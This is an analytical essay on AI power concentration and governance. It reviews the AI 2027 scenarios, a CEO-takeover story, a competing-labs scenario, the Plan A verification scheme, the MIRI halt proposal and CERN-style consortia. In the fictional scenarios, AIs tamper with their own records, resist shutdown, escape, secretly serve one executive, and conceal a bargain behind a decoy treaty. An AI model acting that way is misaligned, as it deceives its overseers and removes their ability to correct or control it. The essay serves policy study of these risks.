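In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning humans can read, and alignment eventually succeeds. The committee then has to settle whom the AI should obey. The document that governs the AI's behaviour is vague, but seems to put OpenBrain's leadership at the top of the chain of command. Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back, partly because some have scruples and partly because the others fear betrayal by their allies or by the AI. Readable reasoning also makes hidden loyalties easier to detect.

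The committee then writes rules for itself. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's governing document, and the committee's formal orders outrank those of any individual leader. Every member can also read records of the others' conversations with the AI. These rules are sensible, but they protect committee members from each other, and nobody outside the committee can read the records.

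The 2028 presidential election tests the arrangement. By March the AI could be the world's best campaign adviser, and the committee's members don't all support the same candidate. They agree to give both major parties the same access. Some members act on principle, while others worry that someone would blow the whistle and that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly. The agreement holds until the election, even though by September the president and several allies sit on the committee and the opposition candidate has few friends there.

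Both candidates can use the committee's AI to write speeches, but the committee still isn't neutral, because it secretly influences opinion on AI, the main issue of the campaign. In May the government releases a smaller version of its superhuman AI to the public, with undisclosed instructions to improve public feeling about AI. The vice president, who is running on the administration's record, trails badly in March and leads by five points in September. *AI 2027* attributes the recovery to new information about the project, a slower arms build-up and a peace agreement with China, and doesn't mention the instructions.

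In AI 2027, voters don't know the real terms of the peace agreement. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a private bargain over resources in space and write a decoy treaty for the public. The American AI reports the whole discussion to the White House, and the administration goes ahead with the plan. When voters ask who controls the AI, the vice president alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to control it, but the vice president answers that Congress is too slow, which is also Aschenbrenner's objection to regulation.

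Life then improves for most people, as poverty disappears and many diseases become curable. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, and the AI advisers on people's phones answer honestly except on certain topics. Around 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding but obvious American control.

An appendix to AI 2027 describes two possibilities for who rules this future. If the committee is divided, members who want to share power could alert Congress, which could demand control for itself and later pass some of it back to the public. Or ambitious members could purge the rest and keep power indefinitely, with an AI advising them on which methods are least likely to fail. They might also fear losing power, because other people's AIs could then uncover how they got it. According to AI 2027, the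 struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028, perhaps without outsiders noticing.

In its summary, the AI Futures Project labels this ending "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and is thankful that most of what the committee does with its power benefits the world. *AI 2027* describes the ending in an appendix as a way to muddle through that relies on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". The best result in the story therefore depends on ten to twenty people choosing to behave well once they have the power to do otherwise, and the election could replace the president but not the executives.

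The most useful safeguard AI 2027 describes is the committee's divided membership, since members who disagree have reasons to watch and expose each other. This works only while somebody outside the committee can act on what they reveal, so a threat to tell Congress is much weaker once the committee's AI is running the police and the army.

### When the chief executive gets there first

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by AI Futures Project in October 2025, drops the assumption that the Oversight Committee behaves well. In this scenario, the head of OpenBrain secretly secures the AI's loyalty before the government steps in. The committee's members still vote and argue, believing that they share power, but the AI works only for him.

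Members of the AI Futures team estimate that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50 per cent likely, that means an overall probability of 1 to 10 per cent. The estimates cover only a lone chief executive and would be higher if they included small groups. They are informed guesses, and the highest is ten times the lowest.

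Kastner's story requires alignment to succeed in time, while checking an AI's real goals remains so difficult that nobody catches the plot. Kastner acknowledges some tension between these assumptions, because developers who can't tell what goals an AI has would struggle to give it the right ones. The story also requires one company to be far ahead of its rivals and run by someone who wants to rule. The AI Futures Project thinks this kind of takeover becomes less likely if alignment is hard enough to need a slowdown coordinated by the government, since officials would be watching the company closely.

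The timing supports Aschenbrenner's best argument, that early oversight is better than late government intervention. But the scenario gives less support to his merger. The president again shuts down OpenBrain's American rivals and gives OpenBrain their computing power. In the slowdown ending, this restores the lead of a project that several people control, while in Kastner's version it removes the chief executive's last domestic competitors. Officials would see much the same committee and merger in both cases, so they couldn't tell whether concentration was helping them unless they knew whom the AI obeys.

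Under the proposed remedies, which begin well before that point, companies would show the government and the public what they are doing, and every employee, including the chief executive, would work under tamper-proof oversight. The most powerful AIs would follow the same published rules inside the company as outside. The AI Futures Project thinks a government concerned enough about the danger could prevent such a takeover considerably more easily than misalignment. It also warns that a head of state could be the one who seizes power, so a government that imposed these safeguards on companies would need them for itself.

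A would-be dictator also has a reason to hesitate, because an AI that obeys him looks basically the same from the outside as one that is using him. He would have to be very sure of his alignment team's work, but he could hardly ask them to check whether the AI obeys him.

### Three companies a month apart

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) increases the number of leaders by giving OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which both start 2027 only a month behind. Veld thought this was closer to the state of the industry in early 2026.

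The companies release their AI sooner because they are competing for customers and investors. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The deaths alert the public months before the Agent-4 memo leaks, which OpenBrain's secrecy prevents in the original story. Congress passes a law giving the Department of Energy access to the most advanced models for testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 4 to 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent at OpenBrain.

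The companies also differ in useful ways. Elaris has a reputation for reliability to protect, so for a while it accepts slower progress to keep its AI's reasoning readable. When OpenBrain's Agent-4 comes under suspicion, the government can use Elaris's model to test it. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 tampers with its own records, but they are enough for the president to order Agent-4's shutdown. In Kastner's scenario, OpenBrain's rivals also audit its AI, but they find nothing because OpenBrain is three to six months ahead. If both scenarios are right, rivals are useful as inspectors only when they are close behind.

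Having more developers raises the chance that at least one gets alignment right, as Veld notes, but it also raises the chance that at least one gets it wrong. If each company independently has a 1/2 chance of success, going from one company to three raises the probability of at least one success from 1/2 to 7/8, and the probability of at least one failure rises by the same amount. Real companies copy each other's methods, so their chances aren't independent, but both probabilities still tend to rise with the number of companies. Whether having more developers is worth the added risk depends on whether a well-aligned AI can contain a misaligned one.

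In Veld's story it can do so only partly. Agent-4 resists its shutdown, escapes and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen begin using it. The United States responds by offering its closest allies seats on the Oversight Committee, with votes on a specific set of high-stakes decisions. Agent-4's spread is dangerous, but it gives bargaining power to allies who were powerless in *AI 2027*, because Washington needs their help to isolate the system.

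Even so, the United States doesn't keep several developers for long. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October, and in November the president has Elaris take over most of OpenBrain's computing power. As before, the country ends up with one main project and an Oversight Committee, but it has been able to choose the more trustworthy company to build the project around. Humans survive and the United States again leads a world government, but misaligned AIs get three-quarters of the resources in space.

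The scenario can't show how much of this comes from having three companies, because Veld also made Agent-4 fight back, made alignment slightly easier, and made the American government somewhat more competent. He acknowledges that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo concedes in a comment on the scenario that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which therefore depends on a cooperative AI as well as a well-behaved committee.

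Veld was surprised by how closely his ending resembled the earlier one, and wasn't sure whether this reflected the limits of his imagination or how events would really unfold. His imagination is a likely explanation, since he says he borrowed the AI-enforced treaty from *AI 2027*. One reader of his scenario suggested naming the real companies, because each has behaved differently and a lead for Google might have different results from a lead for Anthropic. Using real companies would test how much the leader's character matters better than adding two more fictional ones.

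### What players do when they are in the lead

Tabletop exercises bring in people with conflicting aims, who may make moves that a single author wouldn't think of. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one of the AI Futures team's exercises, in which a facilitator from the team guides the players, who can reach endings other than the two in *AI 2027*. But the exercise takes the scenario's speed of AI development as given. It can test what people might do in OpenBrain's position, but not whether any company will be in that position.

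Kokotajlo uses the exercises to check his intuition. He found the upheaval and treaty in Veld's story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the exercises. This is reasonable up to a point, but the same team writes the scenarios and runs the exercises, so a mistaken assumption could easily turn up in both.

Intelligence Rising, a separate game, offers a partial comparison. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions about AI, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Typically, four teams play technology companies and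 governments such as those of the United States and China.

A race usually develops between the companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the designers found that players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. OpenBrain behaves similarly when it assures the president that its systems are fully obedient. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. China considers war for a similar reason in the slowdown ending, and in Veld's story Iran attacks an American company's data centre.

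The resemblance is some evidence, because different researchers designed the two games, but it would be stronger if those researchers didn't share a concern about AI races that could affect how they write the rules. If the rules penalize safety and reward whoever finishes first, most players will race. For the same reason, 43 games with one basic design are not independent observations of how leaders behave.

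Players also risk very little. A real chief executive could lose a fortune or go to prison, and a real president could start a war. This could bias the results in either direction. Players may race because nobody will actually die, or behave better than real leaders because they can't get rich.

Role-play could still be used to learn more about leaders than it has been so far. Organisers could keep the technology and the rules fixed, give the leading project to a company board in half the games and to a government agency in the other half, and record how often each kind of leader delays a system after an ambiguous warning. Any difference would still be in how players behave, but it would at least come only from changing the leader.

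## Scenario as recommendation: many developers in AI 2040

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on a committee behaving well. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, relies less on the character of whoever is in charge. It proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together, inspect each other's data centres, and let companies in many countries reach the same level. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, with no company or government far ahead of the rest.

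In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president offers China a deal. As *Introducing Plan A* describes it, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training new models, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI roughly as good as the best human experts and put enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. If alignment proves harder than the authors expect, the pause can last longer.

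Life still changes quickly during the decade. By 2032–33 the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a citizens' dividend. Kokotajlo sees the dividend partly as a way to spread power, because governments have less reason to care about people who no longer contribute to the economy or the army.

### What each principle lets others check

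Kokotajlo sets out four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*: buy time, publish the research, let others catch up, and keep progress reversible. Each reduces how much outsiders have to take on trust.

The plan gains time by banning the rapid automation of AI research. In a race, the public has to hope that the leader will stop when its AI looks dangerous, even though stopping could give a rival the lead. Under the deal, both sides slow down, and each can check that the other has done so, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can inspect.

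In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures team expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. The team calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan is meant to finish within about ten years.

Companies must also publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including their methods and the values they try to instil. Data centres that serve customers stay private. Kokotajlo mentions a recent experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was more likely to recommend a job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Outsiders can only guess whether anyone at Anthropic intended this. Public training records would let them look for the cause, though he expects many ambiguous cases. He compares the rule to ingredient labels on food, which don't prove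 that the food is healthy but make false claims much easier to catch.

The third principle, letting other companies and countries catch up, mostly follows from the first two. Rivals can copy published methods, and without an intelligence explosion the leader can't pull far ahead. With no large gap between them, the public no longer has to trust the leader not to exploit one. Close rivals can also inspect one another, as they do in Veld's story, and in Plan A the AIs of several companies monitor each other's work.

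The last principle covers what happens if the deal collapses. By then the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so a new race would be faster than the one the deal prevented. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the computing power that the other has built since the deal. Each could give the other a kill switch. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. If leaving the deal brings no advantage, neither country has to trust the other to stay in it.

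### Many developers, two governments

Plan A has no global regulator. The American government regulates American companies and the Chinese government regulates Chinese ones, and everyone can see what the others allow. If Chinese officials think an American training method is dangerous, they can't forbid it, but they can publicise the problem, bargain, threaten and, as a last resort, use the kill switch.

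The forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, which broadly favours the plan, calls published research the regime's main way of deciding what to regulate. Published research gives both governments the same facts, but they may still disagree about how much risk to accept. One commenter on the plan imagines an Indian company whose new model feels smarter than its rivals but doesn't score higher on the standard benchmarks. The lenient Indian regulator has approved the training method, while American officials have received complaints about it and about Brazilian and European models. They all have the same published paper, but it doesn't settle whether India has broken the rules.

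In the scenario, the countries settle such disputes by a majority weighted by bargaining power, so in practice the United States and China decide. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in *Introducing Plan A*.

### Inspecting a computer without reading it

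Neither government will let a rival copy its companies' secrets or its citizens' conversations, so an inspector needs a way to check what a data centre is doing without seeing everything in it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describe a design that works roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips.
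2. The operator keeps the records and gives the inspector only a signed hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and any later change to the record would produce a different code.
3. The inspector picks some records at random, and the operator feeds them into a computer that has no outside connection.
4. That computer repeats the calculations and reports in a format agreed beforehand, for instance that the work matches what the operator declared.

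Random sampling reduces the number of records the inspector has to check. If one record in a hundred is false and every check of a false record exposes it, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Both sides have to trust a few simple analogue parts, which either can examine, but the inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's chips and the operator doesn't have to trust the inspector's discretion.

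None of this reveals an undeclared data centre, so the design still depends on finding the chips first. The equipment also isn't ready, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo expects the first installations to cost several billion dollars, and later ones to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. If those figures are about right, cost is a much smaller obstacle than persuading two hostile governments to install the equipment.

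Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also thinks that workable methods exist for verifying international agreements, but expects severe political difficulty in verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons. This matters because the power grabs that worry Kokotajlo most involve armies of robots. Inspectors could know a great deal about how a company trained an AI but much less about the robot soldiers it controls.

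### The plans the authors turned down

The authors also wrote short scenarios for the president's other options. The table lists the choices as Kokotajlo describes them in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

| Plan | What the United States does | Who holds the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| D ("default") | Lets companies race through the automation of AI research and gives AI a growing role in the military | Probably one to three companies, in partnership with the government |
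| C ("burn the lead") | Regulates, but never enough to lose a lead of a few months over China | The same few companies, under modest rules |
| B | Follows Plan C and also degrades China's AI, perhaps by sabotage | The same few companies, with Chinese rivals held back by force |
| S ("shut it all down") | Agrees with China to stop creating new AI | Nobody gets anything beyond existing models, which stay in use |
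| A | Agrees with China on a verified slowdown | Many companies in several countries |

Plans B, C and D can all begin with negotiations. In the short scenarios, these fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. That refusal leaves a few American companies in the lead.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that Aschenbrenner's merged government project isn't on the list, and argues that a government takeover would be legally possible and popular with voters who dislike AI companies. The reader also doubts that a government frightened enough of superintelligence to make a deal with China would leave the technology in private hands. If the reader is right, Plan A might end up with two national projects inspecting each other, with verification still in place but much less of the diffusion meant to protect people from their own governments.

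AI 2040's authors give estimates ranging from 5 to 20 per cent for the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if governments do, the authors think the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15 per cent, though this also varies by author. Together these guesses imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but recommends it because he thinks the race is worse.

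### Where the trust goes

Plan A greatly reduces the need to trust companies. A company would find it hard to secretly train an AI to be loyal to its chief executive if rivals, academics and journalists could read the training records. For the same reason, Kokotajlo prefers publication to auditors, though he would accept auditors as a fallback. Auditors might be corrupt or incompetent, and they couldn't discuss what they found with outside experts.

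But governments would have to force the companies to publish, as he acknowledges, and a government that can compel publication can also make exceptions. Public records show how a company trained its AI, not what anyone later asks it to do. A president might give abusive orders to an honestly trained system in a private data centre. The public would then depend on the system to refuse, but could at least check whether its developers had trained it to do so.

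One critic of the plan points out that the kill switches would give each government a new power to cripple the other's economy, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but nothing comparable would show that a country had begun a dangerous intelligence explosion, so the decision might rest on a panel of experts who disagree. The critic also objects that the plan explains in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's computers but says almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought transparency and mutual deterrence were better than no deal.

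This is a fair defence of publishing an unfinished plan, but it doesn't explain why the two governments would use the arrangement wisely. In the scenario, both governments choose sensible limits and pause at the right moment, in America's case because AI 2040 assumes wise leaders.

The same inventions could help or hurt, depending on who controls them. The scenario includes reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters use them to question politicians. Kokotajlo says leaders could instead have used them to purge potential whistleblowers. He opposes banning them because a government might then build them in secret, and only the powerful would have them.

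Around 2040 the plan does give a leader great power, and that leader is AI. Once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. In Alexander's example, someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, and the AI refuses. The AI acts as the check that generals and officials provide in Aschenbrenner's account of American restraint, but it is only as dependable as the previous decade's alignment research.

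### Could the plan turn authoritarian?

The critic of the kill switches is also alarmed by how much the two governments could see. If businesses, political campaigns and private citizens all rely on AI, anyone with access to the data centres could observe most of what people do. The plan allows some AI services to keep no record of conversations, but limits how much computing power they may use. By the critic's account, the worldwide caps are 100,000 chips' worth for services with a firm promise of privacy and 100 billion chips' worth for services with none. If use reached both caps, the private share would be about one part in a million. The plan also bans further advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines.

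The critic thinks that governments could keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rules, because the deal contains no penalty for doing so. A commenter in the same discussion argues more generally that almost any plan that controls AI without concentrating power has a similar version that also gives power to whoever carries it out, and that those people have strong reason to prefer that version. China might be happy to sign Plan A without its privacy rules, and the American government might not object.

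One of the authors agreed that the two countries could begin with Plan A and switch to something more authoritarian, but asked whether that wasn't also true of every other plan. Plan A at least gives advanced AI to more companies in more countries and shows the public how they train it. The author thought the plan would still work fairly well with many more private services and without the ban on open weights, although terrorists might then eventually use open models to engineer pandemics. In a later reply, an author added that several governments sharing power, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator.

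The reply is convincing as an argument against Plans B, C and D, which leave advanced AI with fewer people and let the public see less of what those people do. It is weaker on surveillance. Another commenter observes that the American government now has to go to a company for records of conversations, whereas Plan A would give it access to the hardware. The inspection design described above protects an operator's data from a foreign inspector but not from the operator's own government, which could order the company to hand over its stored records.

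Two rival governments will probably watch each other closely for violations that threaten either of them. Neither has much reason to report the other for spying on its own citizens, and they could agree to ignore such spying.

### A halt with no leader

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes something closer to Plan S. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the advance of AI until developers can proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

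The agreement bans any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the known ones.

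Nobody leads under these rules, so nobody has to trust a company or government with superintelligence, but they do have to trust the enforcers. An Executive Council runs the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. Others may join, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes, so that the council can act quickly. They concede that the agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than they see on the current path. Each superpower can independently verify the other's compliance, which makes it harder for either to cheat, but a small country that objected to an inspection would have much less leverage than either of them.

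Plan A also requires companies to publish their methods, whereas the MIRI agreement prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. The ban prevents dangerous ideas from spreading, but it makes the enforcers harder to check. Outside experts can judge a published training method for themselves, but they will find it harder to tell whether officials were right to ban a line of research as too dangerous.

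Kokotajlo is sympathetic to a shutdown and considers it much more reasonable than Plans C or D. He mainly worries that it wouldn't last, since a new president could abandon the agreement before anyone had solved alignment. Alexander cites as a precedent New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. Plan A is designed to finish the alignment work before its own deal breaks down.

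According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI expect Plan A to go wrong earlier, when officials approve AIs that appear aligned but aren't. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. Enforcers of their agreement would therefore have an easier task while it lasts, which is to find chips rather than judge whether an AI is honest. But the agreement is meant to end once development is safe, and unless the Executive Council has grown by then, the United States and China will decide when that is.

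## Historical precedent: consortia modelled on CERN

Plan A and the MIRI agreement would have governments inspect AI development or halt it. Other proposals would have an organisation of states build the AI, and many of them cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. Governments have run CERN together since 1954, which is good evidence that they can manage a difficult technical project. But its research has had little military or commercial value, and some of the rules that make CERN easy to trust may work only because of that.

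### How member states control CERN

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a Council of member states decides what the laboratory does. Each state has one vote, however much it pays. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, a budget needs two-thirds of the states voting, and a new programme needs two-thirds of all members. Two-thirds of all members can also dismiss the Director-General, who runs the laboratory and attends Council meetings without a vote. Going by the country list in CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, CERN now has 25 full members, so 17 governments can dismiss the Director-General.

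The Council also appoints auditors and publishes the accounts and an annual report. Members can therefore see what CERN does, refuse to fund it and replace whoever runs it. Aschenbrenner leaves it to others to write equivalent rules for the government project he proposes.

CERN members' contributions are based on national income. CERN puts Germany's share for 2026 at 20.4 per cent, about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia's at 0.17 per cent, so Germany pays about 120 times as much, though each country has one vote. In 2024, by CERN's figures, Germany, Britain, France and Italy together paid about 60 per cent of contributions and had four of the 23 votes.

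Large contributors have more influence than the voting rules give them. CERN wants to build a new collider for about €16 billion. According to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*, the German research ministry said in 2024 that it couldn't afford its expected share of €4–5 billion. Each member decides for itself whether to join a CERN programme, so the Council could outvote Germany and still lack the money to build the collider.

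### Which rules depend on harmless results

CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. These two rules make CERN attractive as a model because outsiders can check what it does. They would also be the hardest to keep in an AI laboratory, because publishing the weights of a very capable AI, unlike publishing the discovery of a new particle, could give a government's enemies a weapon.

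The convention lets any member withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security interests. This exception presumably matters little in particle physics, but in AI a government could use it to withhold almost anything important that its own researchers knew.

Equal voting probably depends on low stakes too. Germany can accept the same vote as Estonia because losing an argument about an accelerator doesn't endanger Germany. The convention also forbids CERN's staff to take instructions from any government, a rule that is easier to obey when governments have little reason to give instructions.

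Leaving CERN is also fairly harmless. A member can give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, giving up its share in the accelerator, which stays at CERN. But a state that left an AI consortium would take back researchers who knew the methods, and perhaps a stolen copy of the weights.

The powers to dismiss the director, refuse a budget and send in auditors still work when a laboratory keeps its results secret. Auditors with security clearance can examine the laboratory, and a Council can dismiss the director without publishing the reasons. An AI consortium could copy these rules almost unchanged, but governments would have to rely on them much more heavily because outside scientists could no longer check the work.

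### One name for different institutions

"CERN for AI" has become a label for several different institutions. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute survey that found the label on 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects. The label was used for a public counterweight to commercial developers, an international institute for testing models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build the most advanced AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours some version of the idea but lists questions that his own definition leaves open, including which countries would join, who would make decisions, and whether the project would start from scratch or build on existing companies.

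The most important difference for concentration is whether anyone else may keep building advanced AI. CERN is a better precedent for a shared laboratory than for a monopoly. Its convention directs it to cooperate with national laboratories and avoid duplicating their work, and doesn't stop anyone from building a rival accelerator.

### A monopoly created by treaty

In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a 2023 essay for the Financial Times, the AI investor Ian Hogarth proposed giving a single secure facility, the "Island", a monopoly on the most advanced AI work. Futurism quotes his complaint that "a small group of private companies without democratic oversight" could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth. Moving the work to one facility doesn't solve this lack of accountability unless somebody accountable controls the facility.

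Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a similar monopoly in more detail. Only their consortium could train AI with computing power above a set limit. They suggest 10²⁴ operations, as in the MIRI agreement. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs. Later, these governments would also track advanced chips and deny them to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

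The United States and China might found the consortium with a group of other countries, and every state could join later. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines, but most wouldn't have access to the research itself. Scientists would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaking. Member states would receive results only after a security review.

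Hausenloy and colleagues want constant oversight of training and a way to abort any run that shows dangerous capabilities. They also want the consortium to stop building whenever it can't prove that its systems are safe. They don't say who would give either order, and they propose neither a board nor a voting rule, whereas CERN's rules set how many votes its members need to dismiss the person in charge. *Taking control* (2023), another statement of the plan, leaves the judgement to "world leaders and AI experts", two groups that might well disagree.

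Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to be careful because it would have no rivals. It could start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, look for safer designs that perform equally well, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. They also expect it to attract the best researchers, because nobody else could offer them the same resources. It is reasonable to argue that a consortium without rivals would be under less pressure to hurry, but it would also lose the scrutiny of rivals, as OpenBrain does after its merger. Hausenloy and colleagues would also bar departing scientists from similar work elsewhere, so staff who lost confidence in the leadership could hardly threaten to leave for a better-run laboratory.

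Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because they think an AI could become dangerous during training. Testing the finished system would then come too late, so somebody has to watch the training and be able to stop it. They conclude that all such work must happen in one place.

This argument doesn't show that a monopoly is necessary. The ban already requires governments to detect large training runs anywhere in the member countries. If they can do that, they might also be able to supervise permitted runs at several sites, as Plan A proposes, although a single site would make it easier to judge whether a run is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves suggest that the consortium could consist of up to nine coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, because a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research.

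Hausenloy and colleagues' main precedent for the ban is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Industry could switch to safer chemicals, but they admit there isn't yet much evidence for safer kinds of AI. Under their treaty, countries would therefore have to give up a valuable technology before anyone had a substitute.

### A public laboratory among competitors

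The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a CERN for AI that would leave private companies free to continue their own work. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory founded by EU and EEA countries with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive research. Other countries could join as partial members, paying less and working only on less sensitive projects.

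Each full member would send one political representative to the board. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists because AI is already so political that an apparently neutral board would invite covert influence. Unlike at CERN, votes could depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Companies could advise but not vote.

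The board could replace the executive director and would have to approve any significant increase in the scale of the AI being trained. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board and audit the laboratory. The board would stay out of daily operations, so the executive director would presumably be responsible for stopping a training run already under way. This division is sensible while training takes months and warnings come early, but if an AI became dangerous within days, the board might not learn of it until the next quarterly report.

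The laboratory would need its own computing power. In the think tank's first report, from 2024, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, roughly eight or nine times what CERN's members pay. Most of it would buy and house about 200,000 of Nvidia's then newest "superchips" at no more than five sites. The laboratory would handle its weights in stages:

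- It would publish the weights of models that pose little danger.
- It would license riskier models to vetted companies, which would receive the weights.
- It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use them only through its own service.

Petropoulos and colleagues expect the laboratory to be competent mainly because of how it would hire and manage its researchers. They borrow from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives unusually able programme directors a fixed term, an ambitious goal and wide freedom. At CERN for AI, an independent panel would examine each director's plan for three months before the work began. At least a quarter of the spending on staff and computing would go to basic research, so that commercial projects couldn't crowd it out.

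Proposals for a European AI consortium modelled on CERN rely on public control to ensure good faith. They call for a board that answers to voters on strategy but can't interfere in everyday decisions, since governments might otherwise favour projects that help their own industries. CERN's experience suggests that this worry is justified. CERN tracks how much of its spending on supplies goes to each country, and for the year from March 2026 it rates 18 of its 25 members, including Germany and Britain, as "poorly balanced". Governments that follow their returns this closely in particle physics are unlikely to ignore them in a project meant to revive Europe's economy.

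The think tank wants AI development to be centralised within Europe but less concentrated worldwide. Juijn and colleagues argue that scattered European budgets can't pay for competitive AI, but they also distrust a market in which one to five American companies might determine the technology's future. They complain that company boards have failed to restrain chief executives, and that OpenAI didn't give its alignment team the computing power it had publicly promised. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want "multiple centers of innovation", including a public one.

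Creating an accountable European laboratory wouldn't make other developers accountable. Its board could stop it from training a dangerous system, but an American company could train the same system a month later. The laboratory might still reduce the danger if it invented better alignment methods and other developers adopted them.

### What Europe has started

Official plans are much more modest. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. The Commission has since announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as part of its AI Continent Action Plan. In a submission to a Commission consultation, the Centre for Future Generations said RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designed it properly. The think tank also wants data centres and the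 ability to train very large models.

The EU's AI Factories do provide computing power, mainly to start-ups and academics. By early 2025 the EU had capped its investment in computing at €400 million per factory. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that this would buy about 5,000 superchips, a fortieth of what the think tank had proposed. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science Business, criticises the Commission's initiatives as far too small and calls for a pan-European research centre. As announced, RAISE and the AI Factories support research and computing, but neither gives member states a joint vote on whether to train a frontier model.

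### Speed and staff

The critic who calls the idea a distraction thinks a new laboratory would be two or three generations behind the leading companies unless those companies paused. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer won't necessarily win, and point to DeepSeek's success with relatively few resources. Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to pursue several neglected approaches at once, each with a real chance of failing, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods.

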